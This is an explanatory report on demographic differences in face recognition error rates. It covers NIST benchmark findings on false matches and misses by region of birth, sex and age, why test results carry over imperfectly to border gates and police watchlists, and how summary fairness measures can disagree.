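# Demographic differences in face recognition errors: how test results carry over to real use

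## Error rates, thresholds and three ways a test can differ from use

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, automated border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to search for one face among thousands or millions of stored ones. Most algorithms make errors at different rates for women and men, old and young people, and people of different ethnic origin. A difference in an error rate between groups is called a demographic differential.

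Testers measure these differentials on collections of stored photographs or on volunteers. Agencies then cite the results when they want to install a system at a border, in an airport or on a police van, where the people and cameras are different. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) report benchmark accuracy of up to 99.95% and argue that such figures mislead when agencies apply them to a wet street or a full stadium. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether they are right, because it combines several error rates that respond differently to a change of people, cameras or purpose.

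### From a face to a decision

A detector first finds the face in a photograph. A neural network, which the developer has trained on photographs of many known people, then converts the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes the person's identity. The system does this for both the new photograph (the probe) and the stored one (the reference). It then computes a similarity score from the two vectors and declares a match if the score reaches a preset value, the face-match threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the first large study of demographic differentials by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard account of these steps. Each developer defines its own score scale, so a score of 0.8 from one algorithm can't be compared with a score of 0.8 from another.

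Much of the public argument about bias in face recognition began with a different technology, programs that assign a gender to a single photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs of this kind, and one erred on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Media coverage generally failed to distinguish clearly between that task and face recognition, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). The difference matters because face recognition compares two photographs, often of two different people, and the sex, age and origin of both affect the score.

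A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison. The traveller claims an identity by presenting a passport, and the system compares the probe, taken by the gate's camera, with the reference, which is the passport photo. In a one-to-many search nobody claims an identity, so the system compares the probe with the references in a database, such as a police watchlist. It returns every candidate, if any, whose score reaches the threshold. Some investigators use no threshold and have the system return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a person to look through.

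### The error rates

A one-to-one comparison is mated if the probe and the reference show the same person, and non-mated if they show two different people. A search is mated if the person in the probe has a reference in the database, and non-mated if not. Each kind can go wrong in its own way, so each error rate has its own denominator. With T for the threshold and N for the number of people in the database:

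- False match rate: FMR(T) = non-mated comparisons scoring at or above T ÷ all non-mated comparisons
- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = mated comparisons scoring below T ÷ all mated comparisons
- False positive identification rate: FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone at or above T ÷ all non-mated searches
- True positive identification rate: TPIR(N, T) = mated searches that return the right person at or above T ÷ all mated searches

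One-to-one comparisons are measured by false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR), and searches by false positive identification rate (FPIR) and true positive identification rate (TPIR). In mated searches, where the person is in the database, the miss rate is 1 − TPIR. Grother and colleagues prefer to report misses because a fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial, even though the miss rate has doubled from 1.5% to 3%. If a system always returns 50 candidates, it does so even when the person isn't in the database, so FPIR is 100% and the outcome depends on the reviewer's judgement.

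The denominators are easy to get wrong. The rules for the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, define FPIR as the proportion of *returned matches* that do not belong to the traveller, which is a different quantity from the FPIR defined above. Suppose 100,000 searches for people who are not in a database produce 100 false matches, and 100 searches for people who are in it each return the correct match. FPIR is then 0.1% by the definition above and 50% by the EU definition.

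FMR and FPIR are related, though only for some algorithms. If a search is simply N independent one-to-one comparisons, the chance that at least one of them gives a false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With an FMR of 0.003%, a search of 1,000 references has an FPIR of about 3%, and a search of 10,000 references about 26%. A threshold strict enough for a gate can therefore be far too loose for a watchlist. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running tables of group differences, warns that some search algorithms work differently and need a separate one-to-many test. Grother and colleagues had found a few algorithms whose FPIR hardly depended on database size, and some of these had no detectable differences in FPIR between groups.

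A differential in any of these rates can be expressed as a difference or as a ratio. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), the international standard for measuring differentials, gives the example of an FMR of 1% in one group and 3% in another, which is a differential of 2 percentage points or a factor of 3.

### What the threshold does

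Non-mated comparisons mostly give low scores and mated comparisons mostly give high ones, but the two distributions overlap. In an invented example, group A's non-mated scores follow a bell curve centred on 20 and its mated scores follow one centred on 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. Group B's curves are closer together, centred on 25 and 65.

| Threshold | FMR, group A | FNMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group B |
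|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.28% | 0.13% | 6.68% | 0.62% |
| 45 | 0.62% | 0.62% | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 2.28% | 0.62% | 6.68% |

Every score at or above the threshold counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, because fewer non-mated scores reach it, but increases missed matches, because more mated scores fall below it. Since moving the threshold lowers one error only by raising the other, reducing both requires an algorithm or photographs that better separate mated from non-mated scores.

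Group B does worse on both error rates at every threshold. This pattern is realistic. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* summarises a 2021 experiment in which Albiero and colleagues ran the open-source algorithm ArcFace on Caucasian, African American and Asian faces. In all three sets, women's non-mated scores lay higher than men's and their mated scores extended lower. The size of the gap depends on the threshold the operator sets. Raising it from 40 to 50 lowers the FMR for both groups, but group B's FMR goes from 2.9 times group A's to 4.6 times.

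A system could use a different threshold for each group. In the example, raising group B's threshold to 55 would lower its FMR to group A's 0.13% but raise its FNMR to 15.9%. Nearly all real systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Many academic studies nevertheless compare groups at equal FMR, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold without mentioning it. Such a study would show no FMR gap between A and B, and its FNMR of 15.9% for group B would not occur at a gate set to 50. Grother and colleagues objected to this practice in 2019, but according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), most papers on face verification still report group-specific accuracy this way.

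This is also why a performance requirement has to name two rates together. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), which sets the accuracy limits for the EU's Entry/Exit System, requires an FNMR below 1% for face checks at an FMR of 0.05%. It sets no separate limits for women, older travellers or any other group.

### Who bears each error

At a passport gate, a false non-match means an honest traveller has to try again or queue for an officer. This is usually a small nuisance, but a bigger one for someone who faces it on every trip. A false match lets an impostor through, which harms the border authority.

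In a watchlist search, a false positive harms a passer-by who is not on the list and may be stopped, falsely accused or, in immigration cases, detained or deported. A miss harms whoever wanted the person found and benefits the person on the list. A high miss rate therefore puts a group at a disadvantage at the gate but, in a narrow sense, benefits it on a watchlist. Asking whether an algorithm is "biased against" a group makes little sense without specifying which error is meant and what the system is for.

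### Technology, scenario and operational tests

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology test runs algorithms on stored images. A scenario test measures a complete system, camera included, with volunteers in a prototype or simulated application. An operational test measures a system in its actual setting with its actual users.

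Technology tests are the largest kind. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, and a single experiment produced 195 billion non-mated scores. With this much data, it is possible to estimate an error rate of a few in a hundred thousand for a group as narrow as women over 65 from one region. But the photographs already exist when the test begins, so the test cannot measure problems that arise at the camera. If a fixed camera with a narrow field of view crops the top of a tall man's head, the system may reject him before any comparison. A scenario test can detect this problem, but it involves hundreds of people rather than millions.

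Operational tests use the right people and the right cameras, but the tester can't be certain who each person is, as they can with a stored collection. At a live border, a low score may come from an honest traveller with a bad photograph or from an impostor, and the system's log looks the same in both cases. The European Commission's rules for the Entry/Exit System require measurement on live data at least monthly. To measure FPIR, the system takes a traveller whose identity it has just verified, leaves that person's own records out of the database and searches the rest, so anyone it returns is a known false positive. There is no equivalent method for FNMR, and the rules refer to "assumed" mated comparisons because an impostor may be among them. Live measurement also depends on the checks being carried out. Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, reported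 in September that officials had informally allowed the countries to delay full checks with no end date.

### What changes between test and use

**The mix of people.** Take an algorithm with an error rate of 0.1% in group A and 1% in group B. If a is group A's share of the people checked, the overall rate is

a × 0.1% + (1 − a) × 1%.

If an algorithm has an error rate of 0.1% for group A and 1% for group B, its overall rate is 0.55% in a test population with equal numbers of both. If 90% of the users are from group A, the overall rate is 0.19%; if 90% are from group B, it is 0.91%, almost five times as high. The algorithm, the threshold and the risk to each individual are the same in all three cases. Another algorithm with a rate of 0.55% in both groups would get the same overall result in the even test, but its rate would stay at 0.55% whatever the mix of users. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is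 Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) makes the same point about police systems, which can have equal overall accuracy but very different distributions of error.

If the tester has published the error rate for each group, an operator can still predict the overall rate after a change of this sort by putting the local mix into the formula. This doesn't work for groups the test left out, because their error rates weren't measured. Canmetin and colleagues note that the test of live face recognition by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had few participants aged 12 to 18 and none under 12.

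For false matches, the relevant mix is of pairs, because each comparison involves two people. Testers used to pair people at random, so many pairs were, say, a young man and an old woman, whom no decent algorithm confuses. Grother and colleagues showed that FMR rises as the two people become more alike in sex, age and country of birth. They also cite an earlier study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which matching on age, sex and race raised FMR by two orders of magnitude over random pairing. Someone who borrows a passport will presumably pick one whose owner looks roughly similar. The Entry/Exit System's monitoring draws its non-mated references at random from the database, so its measured FMR probably understates how often such a person would succeed. False matches against a watchlist likewise depend on who is on the list as well as who walks past.

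**The images.** A change of camera or lighting can alter each group's error rates, and reweighting the old results cannot correct for that. Missed matches (false negatives) are more sensitive to such changes than false matches. Underexposure hides the features of dark-skinned people, overexposure hides those of fair-skinned people, and a camera at the wrong height catches very tall or short people at an angle. In the 2019 NIST study, the order of the groups by false negative rate changed with the type of photograph. Black people had the lowest rates on US police mugshots, which are taken to a standard meant to suit all skin tones. On hurried border-crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The two sets differ in more than image quality, since mugshots are labelled by race and border photographs by country of birth, and the time between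 the two photographs of a person may differ too. Even so, reweighting the mugshot results could not have predicted the border results.

NIST attributes false matches mainly to the similarity of the faces themselves. It attributes the differences between groups to score distributions that are higher for some groups than for others, as in group B above. This can happen when the training data include too few faces from a group, and it occurs even with flawless portraits. FMR differentials should therefore change less than FNMR differentials when the camera changes. Some recent evidence supports this. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), the ratio between the highest and lowest group FMR across seven open systems was 2.8 to 3.6 on ordinary photographs and 3.2 to 3.9 on CCTV-quality images. However, every group's FMR can rise greatly while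 the ratio stays stable.

The overall error rate can stay the same while the group rates change, so matching overall rates in the test and in live use don't show that the test has carried over. Suppose the even test and the live system both show 0.55%, but 90% of the live system's users are from group A. If group A's error rate is still 0.1%, group B's has risen from 1% to 4.6%.

The **base rate** is the share of people checked who are truly in the database or, at a gate, who truly are impostors. It can change without affecting any of the four error rates, because each is calculated from only mated or only non-mated cases, but it does affect how many errors of each kind occur. If 100,000 travellers, ten of them impostors, use a gate that performs exactly at the EU limits, about 1,000 honest travellers will fail the check, and the expected number of impostors who get through is 0.005. If 100,000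 people, ten of them on a watchlist, pass a street camera with an FPIR of 0.1%, about 100 people who are not on the list will set off an alert. This suggests that how far an officer can trust a match also depends on the base rate.

A tenfold difference in false matches between two groups has almost no effect on honest travellers at the gate, who are affected mainly by the false non-match rate (FNMR). On the street, if the two groups are the same size and one has ten times the other's false positive identification rate (FPIR), about 91 of every 100 people wrongly flagged come from the group with the higher rate.

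## The NIST benchmark: false matches by region of birth, sex and age

The main evidence that false match rates differ widely between groups comes from NIST's 2019 study, which was the first to measure group differences in one-to-many search as well as in one-to-one comparison. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates mostly differed by a factor of less than 3.

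### How the 2019 study worked

The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied the photographs, according to NIST's announcement of the results. The four collections were police mugshots, portraits of people applying for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. The first three mostly meet the standards for a good portrait, but the border pictures do not because time is short and the surroundings vary. NIST used no images from the internet or video surveillance.

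The 189 algorithms came from 99 developers, a majority of the industry. They were prototypes, and the developers may not have sold them in that form. NIST did not retrain or adjust them.

Some of the collections are labelled by country of birth but not by race. For these, NIST used only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable proxy for ethnic origin. This excludes the United States, Britain and France.

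The largest experiment compared false matches across these countries for 126 one-to-one algorithms. For each algorithm, Grother and colleagues first ran 93 million comparisons between mugshots of different people and chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 3 in 100,000 matched, an FMR of 0.00003. They then used that threshold to compare about 442,000 application portraits with a similar number of portraits of other people. Because they knew the sex, age and country of birth of both people in every pair, they could calculate a separate FMR for comparisons between, say, Polish men over 65 and Mexican women aged 20 to 35.

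### False matches by country, sex and age

The table gives results for two of the algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. Each figure is the FMR for pairs of men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

| Country of birth | Imperial | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 9,100 |
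| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

The Imperial column is closer to the usual pattern. Across algorithms, false match rates were lowest for people from Eastern Europe and highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia. Rates for people from South Asia and Central America were in between. East African rates were often about 100 times the Eastern European ones. Grother and colleagues compare this to protecting an account with a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one.

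Almost every algorithm had its highest false match rate when comparing Somali faces with each other. The researchers suspected wrong labels or too small a sample, but ruled out both because the figure for Somali men comes from 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 people, and Somali and Ethiopian faces also matched each other too often. Many of the Somali women in the photographs wear a headdress that leaves only the face visible, which might produce false matches, but the men almost never wear one. The researchers have no explanation for the result.

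Sex had a smaller effect than origin. Women's FMR was two to five times men's, depending on the algorithm, the country and the age group. Rates were lowest in middle-aged adults and rose towards the oldest adults and the youngest children. These effects combine, and for a cluster of algorithms the FMR was about 0.00012 for Eastern European women, four times the target, and about 0.003 for West African women, 100 times the target. In the mugshots, which are labelled by race, American Indians had the highest FMR, and rates for African Americans and Asians were also high.

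The Yitu column shows that high false match rates for East Asian faces are avoidable. Several other Chinese algorithms also avoided them. Training data is a likely but incomplete explanation. Yitu told a meeting in London in 2017 that its training set included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. However, some of the more accurate Chinese algorithms, including Sensetime's, had the usual high rates for East Asians, and algorithms from two developers that NIST understood to be in India and Bangladesh did no better than others on South Asian faces. Yitu's algorithm also did fairly well on West African faces, but its rate for Somali men was still nearly 80 times its rate for Polish men.

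Miss rates depended more on the algorithm than on the demographic group, ranging from below 0.5% for some algorithms to above 10% for others. On the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had higher miss rates than white and Black people. Miss rates were often higher for women and younger people too, but with so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues decline to state a general rule. On the application portraits, the better algorithms missed so few people that group differences were hard to measure.

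Even a hundredfold difference in false match rates can amount to a fraction of a percentage point. When some readers of the 2019 study asked why such tiny rates should matter, NIST answered that they add up in a search of a large database.

### Search algorithms without the difference

In NIST's 2019 one-to-many test, which used 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had the highest false positive rates. Most search algorithms had the same demographic differences as the one-to-one algorithms they were built on. Among the few exceptions, Grother and colleagues single out those from Idemia and NEC. Idemia had publicly explained its method. NEC's algorithm was on many measures the most accurate they had tested, so avoiding the differences did not require giving up accuracy. Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks also supplied algorithms with stable false positive rates across demographic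 groups.

The way some developers build searches helps explain how a search can be more even across demographic groups than a single comparison. In the plain method, the algorithm compares the probe with each reference and sorts the scores. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck last updated in December 2025, describes two alternatives. Some developers adjust the scores afterward, so each final score depends on the whole database and not only on the two photographs. Others arrange the references in a graph or index and compare the probe with only some of them. Adjusting the scores could lower them for a probe that moderately resembles hundreds of references, which may be how some algorithms hold false positives steady.

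In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that NIST's latest search results put it in the top tier for fairness in false positives. This is a vendor's reading of its own results, but it is consistent with what NIST found in 2019.

### What accuracy curves leave out

Researchers usually compare two groups by drawing an accuracy curve for each. The curve plots the false match rate against the false non-match rate as the threshold moves from loose to strict. A real system applies the same threshold to everyone, but the curve does not show which threshold produced each point. Two groups' curves can therefore coincide even when their error rates differ at the same threshold.

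In the invented example in the previous section, group A has non-mated scores centred on 20 and mated scores centred on 70. Suppose a group C has the same spread, but all its scores are 5 points higher, centred on 25 and 75. The two groups' curves are identical, because any pair of error rates that A has at one threshold, C has at a threshold 5 points higher. The curves therefore don't show that at a shared threshold of 45, C has a higher FMR than A (2.28% against 0.62%) and fewer misses (0.13% against 0.62%).

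A similar pattern appears between men and women. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) ran the ArcFace algorithm on four sets of photographs, three of them taken in controlled settings. These three were mugshot-style pictures of African Americans, mugshot-style pictures of Caucasians, and university portraits of Caucasians. On these sets, the curves for men and women were near perfect and very close to each other, but men and women reached the same FMR at different thresholds. The threshold that gave men an FMR of 1 in 100,000 gave women an FMR of about 1 in 10,000, so a system that used it for everyone would produce false matches about ten times as often for women.

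The fourth set consisted of Asian faces from the web, with more varied poses and lighting. In this set, the curves for men and women were far apart, but the thresholds differed less. The gap in false matches was larger in the mugshots, but someone who looked only at the curves would worry about the web pictures instead.

The tenfold figure comes from one algorithm and about 2,300 women. Grother and colleagues found a factor of two to five across many algorithms, so their NIST range is the better guide to typical systems. The point about curves holds for either figure.

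### Why false matches and misses have different causes

Ageing, like bad light and awkward camera angles, causes misses, and its effect is strong enough to make some group differences hard to interpret. Grother and colleagues warn that the higher miss rates for Asian people in the mugshots might reflect longer gaps between their two photographs rather than race. They also cite a laboratory study of 525 volunteers in which group differences on same-day pictures differed from those on pictures taken up to four years apart. Women's mated scores fell below men's when time had passed between pictures. A test on same-day pictures could therefore miss a problem that appears at a passport gate, where the reference photograph may be years old.

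False matches come from the likeness of two faces, so better photography does not prevent them. This bears on an objection by Canmetin and colleagues that benchmark photographs are too ideal to predict errors in real use. NIST concedes in its slide deck that it doesn't hold pictures with every kind of defect and that poor pictures cause more misses. But it replies that false match rates differ widely between groups even on good portraits, so the critics are wrong to assume that only poor images produce high error rates. Poor pictures may widen or narrow the differences in false match rates, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully worked out which. NIST's reply is convincing on false matches, but the critics have a strong case on misses, and NIST largely agrees with them there.

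NIST blames the differences in false matches on a lack of diverse training data and on developers who do not train their algorithms to equalise false match rates across groups. Developers have had little reason to do so, since the main incentive in NIST's own tests, as Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019, was to reduce misses overall.

In a further experiment, Albiero and colleagues trained an algorithm from scratch on equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of pictures of each. Women still had worse score distributions, which suggests that adding more women to the training data would not be enough to close the gap between the sexes.

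They also tested several popular explanations by removing photographs. They measured how far apart the mated and non-mated scores were, in units of the spread of the scores, so higher is better. In the African American mugshots, the separation was 10.3 for men and 8.7 for women, a gap of 1.6. Keeping only neutral expressions reduced the gap to about 1.5, as did keeping only faces with the forehead free of hair and hats. Keeping only photographs with the head level widened it slightly. Makeup had a larger effect. In the Caucasian mugshots, the gap fell from 1.4 to 0.9 when the researchers used only women without makeup. Pictures of the same woman became more alike, but so did pictures of different women, so removing makeup would lead to fewer misses and more false matches.

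### How the current tables work

NIST now publishes results by demographic group as developers submit new algorithms. In 2022 it added a report on how to condense the error rates for many groups into one number. NIST describes the procedure behind its tables of one-to-one results as follows.

For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold that gives an FMR of 0.00003 overall. It compares high-quality frontal portraits of different people who share the same sex, age group and region of birth. With five regions, five age groups and two sexes, this yields 50 rates. The table lists the lowest and highest of these and the ratio between them, along with average ratios for contrasts such as women to men, people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35, and East Africa to Eastern Europe. Each average is taken across the other traits. The ratio for women to men, for instance, draws on 25 combinations of region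 and age, so a surplus of older women in the photographs cannot distort it.

Matching the pairs makes the test much harder. In the 2019 data, it raised the FMR more than tenfold in every country, so the matched rates can be well above the nominal 0.00003 even for the group with the fewest errors.

NIST measures misses on other photographs and at another threshold.

| | False matches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
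| Photographs | two high-quality portraits | airport entry photo and high-quality portrait |
| Threshold set for an overall FMR of | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| Groups | region, age and sex | region of birth |

An algorithm's worst FMR in one table and its worst FNMR in the other are measured at different thresholds, so no system has both. The miss table uses the stricter threshold. An operator who used that threshold would have fewer false matches than the first table lists, while one who used the looser threshold would have fewer misses than the second table lists. NIST's general accuracy ranking uses an even stricter threshold. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives the ranking's default FMR as 0.000001, so a vendor who quotes a miss rate from the ranking and a group ratio from the demographic table is combining results from thresholds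 whose FMRs differ by a factor of 30.

For one-to-many search, NIST runs a separate test with eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth. The database holds border-crossing photos of about 350,000 adults, and the probes are good-quality application portraits. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that Eastern European women have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2%, then measures the FPIR of the other seven groups at that threshold.

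These results depend on who is in the database. The database contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, so a probe of an East Asian woman has many more chances to match a similar stranger. In one example from the table, East Asian women had an FPIR about 200 times that of Eastern European women. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region in the database reduces the ratio to about 60. In another example, West African women had an FPIR 19 times that of Eastern European women, and the same correction raises the ratio to about 50. The correction assumes that false matches occur only within a group and that the algorithm makes its comparisons one by one. NIST warns that its uncorrected FPIR figures do not generalise to other databases, and it uses them mainly to compare algorithms.

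### Recent results

The number of algorithms submitted to the one-to-one test has grown since 2019 to more than 350, and accuracy has improved greatly. But Grother (2026) said in *Face Recognition*, a June talk, that FMR still depends on demographic group for most of the algorithms NIST receives. Singal (2026) reported the same in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, published in September after NIST's latest update.

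Grother's two examples use older algorithms from Innovatrics and Cloudwalk. Both companies had algorithms among the most accurate in the test in March 2026, according to Biometric Update. At the threshold for a nominal FMR of 0.00003 (1 in 33,000), the March 2023 Innovatrics algorithm had an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Each comparison paired people of the same sex, age group and country. The December 2020 Cloudwalk algorithm had an even wider spread across the six countries on the chart, from about 1 in 76,000 for the best group of young men to about 1 in 150 for the worst group, women over 65.

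Among men in a single age group, the Innovatrics algorithm's false match rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 for those born in Poland to 1 in 1,550 for those born in Ghana, a factor of about 15. The factor exceeds 200 only when the comparison also changes sex and age, from young men to old women. A test that reports results separately by region, sex and age would therefore understate the risk for old women from the regions with the highest rates.

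A rate of 1 in 72 matters little at a gate that almost no impostor tries to pass. In a search it could be very serious. Suppose the database contains 72 Nigerian women over 65 and the algorithm compares the probe with each of them independently. The chance that another Nigerian woman over 65 who is not in the database matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/72)^72 ≈ 63%.

For a Polish man aged 20 to 35 and a database with 72 other Polish men in that age group, the chance of a false match is about 0.45%. An operator could reduce the first figure by setting a stricter threshold, but would have to know about it.

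### What a border agency can use

An agency that knows which algorithm runs in its gates can look up in the NIST tables which groups have the most false matches and roughly how large the differences are. These results are the most likely to carry over to real use, since the differences appear even on good portraits and Grother and colleagues found similar patterns at every threshold they tried. The tables can also help an agency choose between suppliers. In the search test, one algorithm had a 200-fold difference, while with another, every group's rate was at most three times the rate for Eastern European women.

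Looking up an algorithm's benchmark results only works for the exact version tested. Developers submit prototypes to NIST, and a supplier may have sold the agency an older algorithm or changed the product since the test. The 2019 advice to know your algorithm, which Grother repeated in 2026, is partly a warning against treating a developer's name as a guarantee of performance.

NIST's rates don't reliably predict those at the agency's own gates, partly because the thresholds differ. The EU's limit for border checks is an FMR of 0.05%, about 17 times looser than the 0.003% in NIST's table, so false match rates at a gate set to that limit would be higher and the ratios between groups might be smaller. The agency also can't simply copy NIST's threshold value, because the same threshold can produce a different false match rate on a different type of picture. In 2019, Grother and colleagues applied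 a threshold set on mugshots to application portraits. Three algorithms, from SIAT, Panasonic and Sensetime, had high false match rates for almost every pair of countries, even though both types of picture are well-lit portraits.

Travellers also differ from the people in NIST's test, because NIST chose countries where birthplace is a good indicator of ancestry, and many travellers come from countries where it isn't. Even the groups from the chosen countries are broad. Nigeria's includes Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller peoples, and NIST has no separate data on them. An agency therefore can't get a false match rate for British or Brazilian citizens, or for its own mix of passengers, directly from these results.

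The benchmark helps least with misses, because they depend so much on the camera, the lighting and the age of the passport photo. NIST's airport entry pictures are closer to gate conditions than its portraits are, but they were taken at American border desks. The agency can get its own evidence on misses by counting how often its gates turn travellers away.

False matches are harder to observe, because an impostor who gets through does not complain. NIST recommends testing the operational system offline, on enough comparisons to measure rare errors, and setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. At a border this could mean comparing gate pictures with the passport photos of other travellers of the same sex, age and nationality and counting the matches, which requires no real impostors. But raising the threshold to protect the worst-off group would cause more misses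 in every group. In the Innovatrics example, the false match rate for Nigerian women over 65 would have to fall more than 450-fold, from 1 in 72 to the nominal 1 in 33,000.

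## Summary measures of group differences and where they disagree

NIST's one-to-one table is based on 50 false match rates per algorithm, so comparing all 350 or so algorithms would mean reading more than 17,000 rates. Buyers want a single number per algorithm so they can rank them, and regulators and certifiers want one because they have to make a yes-or-no decision. In *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard (2022) cite laws and proposals in the EU, the US, Australia and the UK that prohibit discrimination or require an assessment of group differences. At the time there was no standard way to measure either.

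### The main formulas

Suppose a test gives n groups the error rates x₁ to xₙ at one threshold, either all FMRs or all FNMRs. Four measures summarise how far apart they are:

- Worst-to-best ratio: max(x) ÷ min(x)
- Worst over arithmetic mean: max(x) ÷ [(x₁ + … + xₙ) ÷ n]
- Worst over geometric mean: max(x) ÷ (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- Gini coefficient: [n ÷ (n − 1)] × [the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j] ÷ (2n² × the arithmetic mean)

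When all groups have the same error rate, the three ratios equal 1 and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, equals 0. The Gini coefficient reaches 1 when one group has all the errors. NIST publishes all four measures for each one-to-one algorithm, separately for false matches and misses.

Other measures combine the two errors. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR). If A is the largest gap in FMR between any two groups and B the largest gap in FNMR, then

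FDR = 1 − [αA + (1 − α)B],

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on false matches. A score of 1 means no gaps. Both gaps come from a single threshold for everyone, which avoids the trouble with accuracy curves. In a synthetic example with a threshold for an FMR of 1 in 100,000, an even system had an FDR of 0.994 and a very uneven one 0.750.

NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate in 2021. It multiplies the worst-to-best ratio for FMR, raised to the power α, by the worst-to-best ratio for FNMR, raised to the power 1 − α. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) applied both measures to NIST's 2019 mugshot results for 126 algorithms. They also added their own measure, which is α times the Gini coefficient for FMR plus (1 − α) times the Gini coefficient for FNMR.

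### Two systems, two verdicts

In an invented example, system A has FMRs of 1, 1, 1 and 10 per 100,000 in four groups, and system B has 1, 4, 7 and 10.

| Measure of FMR differences | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Largest gap, per 100,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.69 | 0.45 |

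The worst-to-best ratio and the largest gap depend only on the two extreme groups, so A and B tie on both. Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) object in *Sum of Group Error Differences* that a system biased against one group can get the same score as a system biased against several. On that view, B should score worse than A. Yet the three measures that use the middle groups all favour B, even though two groups have more false matches under B than under A and none has fewer. The extra errors in the middle groups raise the average, moving it closer to the worst group.

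The choice of reference point can reverse the ranking of the two systems. Elobaid and colleagues compare each group with the system's overall rate, which also includes pairs of people from different groups. If that rate is 1 per 100,000 for both systems, the groups' FMRs differ from it by an average of 225% in A and 450% in B, so A ranks better.

The measures disagree in the same way for real algorithms. The previous section gave FMRs for men aged 35 to 50 from six countries, for one algorithm from Imperial College London and one from Yitu. The measures for each algorithm's six rates are as follows.

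| Measure of FMR differences | Imperial | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio | 200 | 85 |
| Largest gap, per 100,000 | 663 | 247 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 11.3 | 23.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Yitu's algorithm had the lower FMR for all six countries, but it scores as less equal on three of the five measures because its rate for Somali men stands out more against its very low rates for the other countries. A buyer who chose by the geometric mean would pick the other algorithm, which had more false matches in every group.

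Any measure of spread has this weakness if nobody looks at the error rates themselves. Howard and colleagues observe that a system that rejects every pair of faces is perfectly equal but useless, so they plot their measure against overall FNMR and discard every algorithm that another one matches or beats on both. This cut the 126 algorithms to nine. Among the nine, one from Didi had an overall FNMR of about 0.22% and a score of 0.54, while one from Intellifusion had a higher FNMR, about 0.38%, but a more equal score of 0.37. The plot shows buyers this trade-off between accuracy and equality, but it solves only part of the problem because it omits overall FMR. If A and B had identical FNMRs, the method would discard A.

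### Zero errors, many groups and unequal scales

The worst-to-best ratio is undefined when the best group has no errors, because the denominator is zero. The ratio of worst to geometric mean fails for the same reason, since a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Groups with no errors are common in small tests. If a group's true FMR is 1 per 100,000 and the test makes 50,000 independent non-mated comparisons for it, the chance of seeing no false matches is about 61%. Vemury and Howard still listed the zero-error case as an open question while the international standard was in draft. Dividing by the arithmetic mean or using the Gini coefficient avoids the problem unless every group has zero errors.

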